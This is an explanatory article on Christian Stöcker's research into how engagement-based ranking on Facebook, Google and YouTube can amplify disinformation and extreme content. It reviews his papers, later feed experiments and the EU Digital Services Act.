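# Christian Stöcker's research on recommendation algorithms and disinformation

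## Stöcker's research and the shift from editors to ranking systems

Christian Stöcker (born 1973) is a German cognitive psychologist, journalist and professor of digital communication at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences (HAW Hamburg). He studies the software that Facebook, Google and YouTube use to choose and rank content, and why false or extreme material can do well on these platforms. He studied psychology in Würzburg and Bristol, earned a doctorate in cognitive psychology in 2003, and then studied cultural criticism in Munich while writing for newspapers. He worked at the news site Spiegel Online from 2005 to 2016, where he ran the internet section, Netzwelt, from 2011. HAW Hamburg appointed him professor in 2016.

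His academic work on the subject, in order:

- June 2017: Lischka and Stöcker (2017), *Digitale Öffentlichkeit* ("Digital public sphere"), a working paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Konrad Lischka, the first author, had been deputy head of Netzwelt and by then worked for the foundation.
- 2018: Stöcker and Lischka, *Wie algorithmische Prozesse Öffentlichkeit strukturieren* ("How algorithmic processes structure the public sphere"), a book chapter that shortens the 2017 paper and updates parts of it.
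- January 2020: Stöcker (2020), *How Facebook and Google Accidentally Created a Perfect Ecosystem for Targeted Disinformation*, a chapter on how the platforms' chosen metrics can favour propaganda.
- July 2020: Stöcker and Preuss (2020), *Riding the wave of misclassification*, a paper with Mike Preuss that simulates YouTube recommendations.
- HybriD and NOTORIOUS, publicly funded projects that trace disinformation across platforms. Stöcker had already worked on an earlier project of this kind, PropStop, in 2017.

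Stöcker wrote the Facebook and Google chapter alone, as HAW Hamburg's library record for Stöcker correctly shows. The catalogue of the US Social Science Research Council (SSRC) wrongly lists the four editors of the conference volume as co-authors. The mistake is easy to repeat because one of those editors, Preuss, did co-write the YouTube paper.

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Misinformation is false content passed on without that intent, usually by people who believe it. Stöcker took this distinction from the researcher Claire Wardle in *Information und Desinformation* (2024), a podcast interview by ZEVEDI, a German research centre on digitalisation. Wardle has a further category, malinformation, for material that may be accurate but is presented in a way that distorts. Stöcker's example is a person who talks only about vaccine injuries and never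 about the disease. He avoids the term "fake news", which the experts in a survey by his research group unanimously wanted to drop as too vague. He also suspected that misinformation may be the bigger problem for society, since the people who pass on a lie in good faith give it most of its reach. Software that counts shares does not distinguish between shares made in good faith and those meant to deceive.

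### How editors choose

A gatekeeper is a person, organisation or system that decides which information reaches the public. For most of the twentieth century, the gatekeepers were editors. Since Walter Lippmann's attempt in 1922, researchers have tried to list the criteria, called news factors, that journalists use to judge whether an event is worth reporting.

The best-known list of news factors comes from Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge, who in 1965 studied how four Norwegian newspapers had covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Their twelve factors include threshold, meaning that an event has to reach a certain size before a newspaper reports it, as well as unexpectedness and reference to elite people. Galtung and Ruge proposed that the factors add up and that a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. For example, a minor car accident becomes news if a head of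 state was in the car.

Their list also includes negativity, and they argued that newspapers play up the features that got an event selected, which gives readers a skewed picture of the world. Editorial selection was therefore never a neutral baseline for comparison with software. Lischka and Stöcker rely on a later, simpler scheme by the journalism scholar Siegfried Weischenberg. Its two main factors are importance, which covers the extent and consequences of an event, and audience interest, which covers proximity, prominence, timeliness and human interest. Importance dominates in hard news such as politics, and audience interest dominates in soft news such as celebrity stories.

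In both schemes, a person judges the event, usually before any reader has seen the story. Besides weighing news factors, German newsrooms work under a press code that puts respect for the truth first and requires journalists to mark rumours as rumours.

### How a recommender system chooses

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders content for a user based on past behaviour and properties of the content. It typically narrows a huge pool of items to a set of candidates, predicts how the user will respond to each, and sorts them by that prediction. Large platforms combine two classic ways of making the prediction.

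Collaborative filtering bases its suggestions on the behaviour of other people. If Anna and Ben have both watched videos A, B and C, and Ben has also watched D, the system suggests D to Anna. It needs no information about what D contains. Content-based filtering compares features of the items, such as their titles, descriptions or topics, and suggests items similar to those the user chose before. Unlike collaborative filtering, it can suggest a video that nobody has watched yet.

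Modern ranking systems often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that places a video or text as a point in a space where similar items lie close together. Users can have embeddings too. A simple system predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If a user has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a video with the embedding (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while one with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the system ranks the first video higher. Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of entries, and the system learns them by adjusting the numbers until the scores match recorded behaviour. An accurate video about vaccines and a false one can easily have similar embeddings, because they share a vocabulary and perhaps an audience. The score does not account for accuracy unless engineers add a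 separate measure of it.

This leaves open what counts as a response. Google and Facebook both name relevance as their goal, but Lischka and Stöcker object that relevance is a human concept nobody can measure directly, so the companies measure something else as a proxy. Their paper opens with an example from Facebook, which had treated a click on "hide post" as a sign of dislike. In 2015, someone noticed that 5 percent of users accounted for 85 percent of the hidden posts. These users hid nearly everything, including posts they had just commented on. Interviews showed that they were content and were tidying up, the way some people clear an inbox. Facebook then stopped treating every hidden post as a sign of strong displeasure.

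### The platforms as gatekeepers

Survey figures from 2016 in Lischka and Stöcker show that 57 percent of German internet users regularly informed themselves through search engines, social networks, video sites or messengers. Google reached 37.9 percent and Facebook 24.1 percent. Only 6 percent called social networks their most important news source, and Lischka and Stöcker conclude that the platforms were a relevant but not decisive influence on public opinion.

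Anyone can now publish, but whether an article reaches an audience depends on how users and ranking software interact. This is determined for each article separately instead of for a whole newspaper. To find out what determines the ranking, Lischka and Stöcker collected the publicly known ranking signals, the measurements a platform uses to order content. Google spoke of more than 200. The table lists the main kinds as of 2017.

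| Kind of signal | Google Search | Facebook News Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Words, title, web address, freshness | Format (photo, video, text, link), recency |
| User | Query, location, language, earlier searches | Past likes and hides, time spent looking at posts, profile data |
| Other people's reactions | Links from other sites, clicks, speed of return to the results | Likes, comments, shares, hides, speed of return from a link |
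| Tie between user and sender | Not a known signal | Friendship, earlier clicks, comments and page visits |
| Human judges | Paid raters, who test changes to the ranking | Paid raters and daily user surveys |

A news factor describes an event. Most of these signals describe what people did with a post or a page, and the few content signals on the Facebook side have little to do with meaning. Facebook favoured videos that people watched for more than three seconds or with the sound on, and explained that videos are more engaging than other formats. Lischka and Stöcker infer that many of Facebook's signals, perhaps all, serve to predict engagement, the combined count of reactions, shares and comments that a piece of content receives. (They also count clicks, and Stöcker and Lischka later widen the term to include the duration of use.)

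Stöcker and Lischka give several reasons to distrust reactions as a measure of relevance. People share things to show which group they belong to or to please friends, as well as to inform. They click using what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, thinking that is fast, effortless and prone to systematic error. They can also react only to what the ranking has already shown them, so the platform partly produces the signal it measures. Stöcker and Lischka report that the number of new connections per day doubled as soon as Facebook introduced its "People You May Know" suggestions. The ranking then used those connections as evidence of who matters to whom.

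Users may take the order of results as a judgement of quality. In 2017 the actor William Shatner argued on Twitter with David Gorski, an oncologist who writes against anti-vaccine claims. Shatner googled Gorski and sent his 2.5 million followers a defamatory article from a conspiracy site called TruthWiki. When asked why he had not used Gorski's Wikipedia entry, he said that TruthWiki had ranked higher in the results.

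The 2017 paper sums up Facebook's principle as "fit trumps respect for the truth", and its English summary adds that values such as truthfulness play no role in how algorithms determine relevance. The 2018 chapter repeats the claim, but the authors' own evidence shows that it is too strong. Google instructed its raters, in a 160-page handbook, to assess a page's expertise and trustworthiness, with special care for health, finance and news. Facebook announced signals for "authentic" content in January 2017. Neither company published how much these measures counted, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the known signals mostly record satisfaction and use, and that outsiders could not check how much weight accuracy had.

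### One event, two judgements

Suppose the council of a town of 80,000 votes one evening to close the emergency department of the town's only hospital. The editor of the local paper readily decides to lead the next day's edition with the story, because the closure affects many people, has serious consequences, is close to home and has just happened. A reporter checks the minutes and calls the hospital. The reporter also hears a rumour that the council had settled everything in secret months earlier, but leaves it out after failing to confirm it.

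An engagement ranking compares posts by the responses they get, without assessing the vote itself. Suppose the system shows 1,000 people the paper's report and another 1,000 a furious post by a resident who states the secret deal as fact. The report gets 12 reactions, 6 comments and 4 shares, a total of 22. The resident's post gets 40, 55 and 30, a total of 125, so the system ranks it first, regardless of whether there was a secret deal. If the system then shows the resident's post to 10,000 more people and the report to 1,000 more, the same response rates yield 1,250 new responses for the post and 22 for the report. The resident's post drew not quite six times as many responses per viewer, but it gets about 57 times as many new responses because the system also showed it to ten times as many people.

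Real feeds are less crude and correct for some of this, so a loyal reader of the paper's page might well see the report first. Some evidence supports the direction of the example, though. Both texts cite a study by Stefan Stieglitz and Linh Dang-Xuan of 5,636 posts on the Facebook pages of German political parties in 2011. Posts with more negative wording received more comments, while positive wording showed no such relation. The same researchers also counted retweets on Twitter, where emotional wording of either kind was associated with more retweets, and negative wording had an extra advantage in only part of the data. Editors like bad news too, as Galtung and Ruge found, but the ranking has no equivalent of the reporter's phone call.

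### Filter bubbles and the limits of the evidence

If a system keeps showing people what they have responded to before, they might end up seeing only what they already believe. The activist Eli Pariser called this the filter bubble in 2011. Lischka and Stöcker took the worry seriously but found little clear evidence either way.

Three Facebook researchers published the most direct test in 2015 and found a small effect. They reported that the ranking showed conservatives about 5 percent less content from the other political side than their friends had shared, and liberals about 8 percent less. Users' own choices narrowed what they saw more than the ranking did. Critics such as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci answered that this comparison played down the finding, because the ranking's effect was real and new regardless of what users chose.

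A study of 50,000 US internet users found that articles people reached through social media or search were associated with more ideological segregation than articles on news sites they visited directly, but also with more exposure to opposing views. Both effects were modest, and most people went to the home pages of their usual mainstream outlets. The data came from spring 2013, well before the 2016 election campaign made the question urgent.

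Between 1996 and 2012, an index of political polarisation in the United States rose by 0.38 points among people aged 75 and over but by only 0.05 among adults under 40, although the older group used the internet and social media least. Ranking systems can therefore hardly be the main cause of the overall rise, though they may still have affected some heavy users. In the Netherlands, which has many parties, researchers found no clear link between reading news that people agree with and holding more extreme views.

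Lischka and Stöcker cautiously conclude that ranking amplifies other influences, and that together they increase polarisation in at least some users, most plausibly those who already hold extreme views. They repeat this conclusion in a shorter 2018 text, which keeps the Dutch study but leaves out the Facebook study, the study of 50,000 users and the age comparison. The remaining evidence is mainly research on conspiracy communities and neo-Nazi forums, so the 2018 text makes the polarising effect look better supported than they had found it to be in their earlier review.

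## How ranking by engagement can promote disinformation on Facebook and Google

In his 2020 chapter, Stöcker asks why propaganda and false stories do so well on platforms that nobody built to promote them, whereas his earlier work with Lischka asked mainly whether ranking polarises people. He attributes this success to a feedback loop. People respond more to emotional content, the people who respond most are not typical users, and the interfaces encourage quick responses. The ranking software then treats those responses as evidence of relevance and shows the content to more people, some of whom also respond. He applies the argument to Facebook, Google Search and YouTube, where the measure is watch time.

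Stöcker uses "accidentally" in the chapter's title because the companies optimise for behaviour they can turn into advertising revenue, and the spread of disinformation is an unintended by-product. He uses "targeted" to describe propaganda that someone made and published for a purpose. The word often refers instead to advertising, as in a New America report, covered by the Columbia Journalism Review, on political messages that reach selected people and remain invisible to everyone else. The loop Stöcker describes can spread a post without an advertising budget if people react to it.

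### The feedback loop

The loop starts with emotionally charged content. Stöcker considers it well established that such content gets more engagement, though he concedes that the picture is less clear-cut than the studies he cites by Stieglitz and Dang-Xuan suggest. In the 2024 ZEVEDI interview, he says this favours disinformation because its makers are not bound by reality and can design a story to cause as much outrage as possible.

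In a 2018 German survey, 15 percent of people who placed themselves in the political centre sometimes clicked a reaction to news on social networks, compared with 19 percent on the far right and 27 percent on the far left. Commenting and sharing followed a similar pattern. People who disagreed that the news can usually be trusted were also more active than those who agreed or were undecided.

The interface makes responding easy. In the 1990s the Stanford behavioural scientist B.J. Fogg founded captology, the study of computers as tools for changing attitudes and behaviour. His former student Nir Eyal turned such ideas into advice for product designers, including the rule that "doing must be easier than thinking". Eyal also recommends variable social rewards. Users who open an app do not know how many likes or comments are waiting, and the uncertainty draws them back, as it does with a slot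 machine. Stöcker infers that such designs favour Kahneman's System 1, which tends to accept suggestions uncritically and to overrate the likelihood of extreme events.

Finally, the ranking software counts the responses. Readers may then take a high ranking as a sign of quality, as William Shatner did with the TruthWiki article.

A small group can drive the loop, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system shows two articles to 1,000 people each, of whom 900 are moderates and 100 hold extreme views. The accurate article gets a response from 2 percent of both groups, for a total of 20. The false one gets a response from 1 percent of the moderates and 31 percent of those with extreme views, for a total of 40. If the system divides the next round of views in proportion to responses, the false article gets two thirds of them. It still draws twice as many responses per view, so the ratio of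 its views to the accurate article's doubles with every round. Its share rises to four fifths and then to eight ninths, even though the moderates, who make up 90 percent of the audience, are more likely to respond to the accurate article.

In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) study a loop of this kind in a formal model and conclude that ranking by popularity can increase both misinformation and polarisation. How many people see the false article depends on whether the ranking is personalised. My example gives everyone the same ranking. A personalised system would learn that moderates rarely respond to the false article and would show it mainly to the people who do. Stöcker writes that the loop "inevitably" makes more users aware of such content, but with personalisation it may mostly show more of it to the same users.

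### The Merkel articles

The Facebook case comes from the journalist Karsten Schmehl, who used data from the analytics company BuzzSumo to find the ten articles about Chancellor Angela Merkel with the most Facebook engagement between 2012 and 2017. He found that seven were false, including the top two. One claimed that Merkel wanted Germans to simply accept violence by migrants, the other that she had announced her resignation. Of the other three articles, two were opinion pieces strongly opposed to her and one was an ordinary news report.

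Stöcker argues that the loop explains this result. The result is consistent with the loop, but ten articles from the very top of a list are weak evidence about the thousands below them. Engagement totals also cannot isolate the effect of ranking. An outrageous story would collect many shares even in a feed that showed the newest posts first, because people would pass it on to their friends. Measuring the effect of ranking would require knowing how often Facebook displayed each article and how often a different ranking would have displayed it. The seven articles are also not necessarily all disinformation, because an author can publish a false article without meaning to deceive.

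### The Google searches

In January 2017, Stöcker typed "ist der holoc" into Google's German site in a browser that was not logged in. The second suggested completion was the question whether the Holocaust is a lie. Four of the top six results promoted Holocaust denial, which is a crime in Germany. He alerted Google, which tried to fix the problem. By May, the suggestion had moved up to first place, and the first page of results still contained four denial sites. Some ranked lower than before and others were new, which he took as a sign that their operators were constantly working on their search rankings. Google later blocked most suggestions around the term.

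In February 2019, Stöcker typed "Impfungen sind" ("vaccinations are") into Google. The first suggestion was "Impfungen sind Gift" ("vaccinations are poison"), and four of the top five results came from anti-vaccination activists.

Stöcker's explanation centres on dwell time, which is how long a visitor stays on a page. A search engine may count a long stay as a sign that the page answered the query. But a new parent who is unsure about vaccination may read all of a credible-looking warning out of worry. In the ZEVEDI interview, he explains the denial sites differently. Convinced deniers, he says, stay because they like what they find. A ranking based only on dwell time cannot distinguish these visitors from someone reading a reliable medical guide.

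This is plausible, but Stöcker had no dwell times for any of the pages. Google does not publish its full ranking criteria, and his list of user signals comes from a specialist in search engine optimisation. He suggests laboratory studies of how people behave on such pages.

The chapter also contains a rival explanation, the data void. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd use this term for a search term on which little relevant material exists, or on which most of what exists is bad. Historians have little reason to publish pages asking whether the Holocaust is a lie, so deniers' pages may match those words best. If so, a search engine that ignored clicks and dwell time could still have put them near the top. Stöcker treats data voids as an additional opportunity for extremists, but they may account for much of his Google evidence. They also have a different remedy, which is to publish better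 pages, whether or not the ranking signals change.

Stöcker says he chose all these examples because they were bad, and for their breadth and their political and social relevance. They show that the systems could fail on important subjects, but not how often that happened. He accepts that Google's ranking works well in many cases.

### Who responds, and to what

Later research broadly supports the link between hostility and engagement. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news media and members of Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political group about twice as often as posts about their own. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026) reviews some evidence that sources of misinformation on Facebook draw disproportionate engagement per follower.

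The survey is weaker support for the claim that extreme users produce an outsized share of engagement, because it measures how many people in each group sometimes react, not how often they do so. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, with 800 in the centre and 100 at each end, the survey's rates would mean that 120 people in the centre sometimes react, compared with 46 at the two ends together. The ends would produce most of the reactions only if their members reacted far more often than those in the centre.

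The far left was the most active group in the survey, while most of Stöcker's political examples come from the far right. Eagerness to click therefore cannot explain why right-wing material did so well. Distrust of the news media might explain it, as might the organisation and motivation of the people producing the material, which he also mentions.

### Experiments that isolate the ranking

Researchers can separate the effect of ranking from the effect of users' tastes by giving similar people different feeds. The best-known early test took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for a random group of users and published the results in 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that these users spent less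 time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the change had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

In that study, users saw more content from untrustworthy sources in the chronological feed than in the normal ranked feed, which contradicts Stöcker's argument. However, Facebook had emergency measures against misinformation in place around the election, so the result may not apply to its ranking in calmer months, let alone in the years of the Merkel articles.

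On Twitter, now X, engagement ranking selected angrier tweets than a chronological feed would have. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. They compared the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user with the ten newest from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. Political tweets chosen by the ranking expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological set (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary), and the difference across all tweets was 0.47. The ranking also selected tweets with more hostility towards the other political side.

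This study also offers some support for the System 1 part of the loop. People spend more time on the platform when it uses the ranking, but participants said they valued the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed. But when Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, hostility fell mostly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so people still seem to be partisan when they think carefully.

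William Brady and colleagues built their own feed rankings on the social network Bluesky. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 US partisans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, ranking by engagement increased the moral outrage and political content participants saw by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. It did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared, so there was no sign over the two months that it led them to add more outrage of their own to the feedback loop.

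An experiment by Gauthier and colleagues may explain why the Facebook study, which only tested switching the algorithm off, found no effect on attitudes. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for people who were used to it had no effect. The researchers found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would stay in their feeds after it was switched off. However, the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

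The X feeds are also relevant to Stöcker's contrast between editors and ranking systems. News organisations supplied 26.7 percent of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3 percent in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists was 21.5 percent in the chronological feed and 27.3 percent in the algorithmic one. Some of this difference may reflect the preferences of X's owner as well as the pursuit of engagement.

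In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 under a new title, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,256 users of X. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them down or added more of them for a week. People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, ranking by engagement may promote hostile posts partly because it promotes political posts.

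The experiments support Stöcker's claims about anger and outrage more than his claims about disinformation. Neither Milli and colleagues nor Piccardi and colleagues checked whether posts were true. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* notes that some audits of X have found that its ranking amplifies low-credibility content. The Facebook experiment suggests the opposite. Whether ranking by engagement promotes falsehoods probably depends on what other factors a platform includes in the ranking.

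### Remedies and the Digital Services Act

Stöcker thinks the easiest first step is to make users aware that a high position reflects earlier users' behaviour and is little evidence of quality. He also wants institutions to publish better material on contested subjects and make it easy to find. He notes that German public broadcasters' news was often missing from YouTube, partly for legal reasons. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, had done better, with highly ranked pages that name and rebut common claims against vaccines.

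Stöcker is less hopeful about fact-checking. Facebook worked with outside organisations that checked widely shared posts, and it attached warnings to posts that failed the check. At least one partner left, citing the volume of content and the need to update checks by hand. He expects manual checking to fall short wherever software distributes the content. Meta ended the programme in the United States in 2025.

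Stöcker's argument points most directly to changing what the platforms optimise for. He calls this harder and slower but advisable, warns that it could lead to companies policing political thought, and does not propose a specific new target. Later researchers have tried some. Brady and colleagues' third Bluesky feed gave less weight to extremely active users and toxic posts. According to Northwestern University, people saw less outrage than with engagement ranking and, after the election, enjoyed the platform more. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a larger test, in which 9,386 people used either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The alternatives reduced hostility between the parties' supporters by an average of only 0.03 standard deviations. Redesign seems feasible, but its effect on attitudes may be small.

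The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, regulates recommender systems but does not prescribe what they should optimize for. Online platforms, except those of small companies, must explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Every year they must assess whether their services, including the design of their recommender systems, endanger elections, public debate or public health, and act to reduce the risks they find.

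A feed without profiling can still rank posts by overall popularity, so this option does not necessarily break the loop. Switching the algorithm off may also have a limited effect, because Gauthier and colleagues found that people who did so kept following the accounts it had led them to follow.

The act also gives approved researchers a right to request platform data. In the ZEVEDI interview of June 2024, Stöcker complained that this was not yet working. The detailed rules took effect only in October 2025. He said that researchers could not even ask 1,000 people to let them inspect their Facebook feeds without breaching the platform's terms. Milli and Gauthier and their colleagues had by then used browser extensions to collect Twitter and X feeds from hundreds of volunteers. Stöcker considered the lack of insight even worse for TikTok, where each user sees a different stream of videos.

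Otherwise the interview extends the 2020 argument. Stöcker adds that TikTok shows a new video to about ten accounts, then to 100 and then to 1,000 if enough people respond at each stage. He also puts his conclusion more strongly. He wrote in the chapter that optimising for engagement or watch time "can" amplify disinformation, but he says in the interview that such targets always lead at least part of the audience to more extreme content. The experiments do not support "always", and the lack of data he complains about is a reason for caution.

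Stöcker says a democracy cannot ban lying in general, because some authority would have to decide what counts as a lie. But the right to free expression does not include a right to reach an audience, so platforms could leave a false post online and stop recommending it. Someone would still have to decide which posts to stop recommending, so this approach has a milder form of the problem he sees in a ban.

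## Whether YouTube recommendations lead viewers to extreme videos

YouTube is the third platform Stöcker discusses in his 2020 chapter. In 2012 the company announced that it would suggest the videos that keep people on the site longest, counting time spent on later videos as well as the next one. In 2016 its engineers argued that this was better than ranking by clicks, which often promoted deceptive videos that viewers did not finish. Stöcker thinks watch time has much the same weakness as engagement, since fear and outrage can also keep people watching. The popular term "rabbit hole" refers to the worry that recommendations become more extreme the longer someone watches.

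### The Chemnitz videos

On 26 August 2018 someone fatally stabbed a 35-year-old man in the eastern German city of Chemnitz, and police arrested an Iraqi and a Syrian. False rumours spread online, including that the victim had been protecting a woman from rape and that a second person had died. Far-right crowds attacked police, journalists and people they took for migrants. A man from Bavaria who called himself Chris Ares then posted a simple video repeating several of the rumours. By 2 September it had more than 400,000 views and was the second most viewed clip about the events.

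The social media analyst Ray Serrato looked up the ten most viewed clips. By his count, seven came from far-right or conspiracy accounts or from the Russian state channel RT Deutsch, one was an interview with a leader of the far-right party AfD, and two were independent journalism. Serrato also collected the videos YouTube listed as "related" to these ten and classed most of them as far-right, anti-Muslim or conspiracy material. Stöcker notes that Serrato did not publish his classification method in detail, which makes the result hard to check.

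A list of the most viewed clips also doesn't show how people reached them. Ares's supporters could have shared the link elsewhere, and a list of related videos shows only what YouTube recommended, not what anyone clicked. To connect recommendations to views, Stöcker relies on a study from 2010, eight years before Chemnitz, which found that related-video recommendations were the main source of views for most videos on YouTube.

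He also cites other researchers, whose evidence varies in relevance. O'Callaghan and colleagues (2015) found that people who opened an extreme-right video were likely to get recommendations for more. This is direct evidence about recommendations, but only for people who have already found such a video. Jonathan Albright searched for "crisis actor", a term from the conspiracy theory that US school shootings are staged. The recommendations attached to several hundred results led him to about 9,000 videos with a combined four billion views, though those views did not necessarily come from recommendations. Joachim Allgaier found that 107 of 200 climate videos opposed the scientific consensus. Of these, 16 denied human-made climate change and 91 spread conspiracy theories about climate engineering. He found the videos through YouTube's search function, so his study is not evidence about recommendations.

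### Contextually inappropriate content

The chapter repeats an account by Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube developer, that recommendations lead people who keep watching towards ever more extreme videos. But six months later, Stöcker and Preuss concluded from the engineers' 2016 description that the way YouTube's system works does not drive users to more extreme content. They suspected that the system misclassifies some videos and that users amplify these mistakes by watching the videos.

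Their subject is also broader than disinformation. They call a recommendation contextually inappropriate if it brings a video to an audience it was not meant for, or to one that it might shock, mislead or harm. In one example, children watching "Peppa Pig" ended up on violent parodies of the cartoon. In another, YouTube recommended families' harmless videos of their children to people who had been watching sexually suggestive material, which harms the uploaders rather than the viewers. Moderators who see such a video on its own have no reason to remove it, and the harm may occur in a few isolated viewing sessions that nobody else sees.

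### How a misclassification spreads

According to the 2016 description, YouTube's system first picks several hundred candidate videos, based largely on the behaviour of similar users, and then ranks them for the individual viewer. The first stage uses embeddings, in which videos that people often watch in succession move closer together.

Suppose the system places a violent parody near the real cartoon because the two share a title and characters. It suggests the parody after the cartoon, and some children keep watching, out of curiosity or because nobody is there to stop the video. The system then records the two videos as a pair, moves them closer together, and suggests the parody to more children.

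Stöcker and Preuss suspect that very active groups of users have an outsized influence on this process. But they point out that YouTube considered only a fixed number of recent views and searches per user, which limits that influence. They did not know how often YouTube retrained the system. Frequent retraining would help both new hits and mistakes spread quickly.

The simulation has 10,000 videos and 1,000 users. Each video has a "real" position in a 256-dimensional cube, which represents its content, and an "apparent" position, which is the real one plus an error of about 10 percent. The recommender uses only the apparent positions. Whenever a user watches two videos in a row, their apparent positions move slightly closer together, while the real ones stay fixed. A suggestion counts as inappropriate if its real position is farther from the previous video's real position than two random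 points are from each other on average.

That average distance is about 6.53. For two random numbers between 0 and 1, the squared difference averages 1/6. Over 256 dimensions this adds up to 256/6 ≈ 42.7, whose square root is about 6.53. Stöcker and Preuss use the upper bound for the exact average given in MathWorld's *Hypercube Line Picking*, also 6.53, as their threshold. The squared difference has a variance of 7/180 per dimension, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(256 × 7/180) ≈ 3.2. Dividing this by twice the distance gives a standard deviation of only about 0.24 for the distance.

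Almost all pairs of random videos are therefore nearly the same distance apart. Even the nearest of 10,000 random videos is typically about 5.6 away, only 14 percent closer than average. Stöcker and Preuss warn that distance and neighbourhood are fragile concepts in so many dimensions. They cap the combined pull on a video at about 6.5, although a shift of 0.9 could turn an average video into a nearest neighbour. Most pulls partly cancel out, but they concede that the pulls are probably still too strong. On the real YouTube, similar videos presumably form clusters, and an unrelated video would have to move much farther to join one.

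### What the simulation found

Stöcker and Preuss varied how often autoplay chose the next video and how often users accepted appropriate and inappropriate suggestions. Otherwise, users picked a random video, which represented a search. They ran each setting for ten rounds of training and recommendation and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Autoplay | Appropriate suggestions accepted | Inappropriate suggestions accepted | Result |
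|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | Share of inappropriate suggestions stays the same |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | Inappropriate suggestions and views rise steadily |
| 0% | 50% | 0% | Inappropriate suggestions rise, though nobody watches them |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | Inappropriate suggestions rise faster, and views rise slowly |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | Inappropriate views reach 7 to 8 percent |

The authors doubt that a platform can prevent the problem completely, mainly because of what the third row shows. Even users who reject every inappropriate suggestion affect which videos are placed near each other by watching the appropriate ones, and some videos end up next to others they have little to do with. A recommender system could avoid this by ignoring what people watch, but then it would no longer do its job.

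The last row is the setting that Stöcker and Preuss hoped was realistic. Users watched about twice as many inappropriate videos as in the fourth row, although they accepted far fewer by choice. Stöcker and Preuss attribute this to autoplay, but all three percentages differ between the two rows, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. The second row is better evidence because it differs from the first only in autoplay. Even there, part of the result follows from how the model defines autoplay, which is accepting a suggestion without considering whether it fits, whereas a real viewer can stop a video after ten seconds.

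The simulation shows that small errors can grow without anyone intending it when a system treats videos watched in succession as similar. It cannot show how often this happens on YouTube, because it uses no real videos, has no second ranking stage, and assumes that all users behave alike. The authors call the results rough and qualitative. The simulation also does not measure extremity, so an inappropriate suggestion could just as well be a cooking video recommended during a physics lecture.

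The authors think the simplest remedy would be to abolish autoplay, which YouTube introduced in 2015. They doubt the company would agree, because a YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for 70 percent of watch time. A regulator could instead limit how long autoplay runs or how many videos it plays in a row, after which the user would have to start a new search. The authors also want better ways for users to report bad suggestions, a requirement that YouTube act on those reports, and warnings for parents and uploaders.

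### Early audits and the changes of 2019

In *Systematic review*, Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022) screened 1,187 studies and kept 23 on whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to problematic content. They judged that 14 implicated the recommender system, two did not and seven had mixed results. They grouped Stöcker and Preuss's simulation with the studies of content unsafe for children, although the simulation does not represent either children or content.

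The count is less decisive than it looks, because Yesilada and Lewandowsky assumed that all the studies were of equal quality, and only four of the 23 took account of personalisation. Many of the others followed links from video to video, which shows what a viewer could reach. One such study estimated an 18.8 percent chance of reaching at least one video related to incels, an online subculture hostile to women, within five random steps from a harmless video. Real viewers do not choose at random, so the figure is a poor guide to how many would get there. Another of these studies found that moves from safe to unsafe children's videos were rare, while moves from one unsafe video to another were common.

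In early 2019 YouTube said it would recommend less "borderline content", such as false miracle cures or claims that the earth is flat. The company estimated that this would affect fewer than 1 percent of videos, Scientific American reported. YouTube later described a wider policy of removing harmful videos and promoting authoritative sources, and in 2021 it banned anti-vaccine content.

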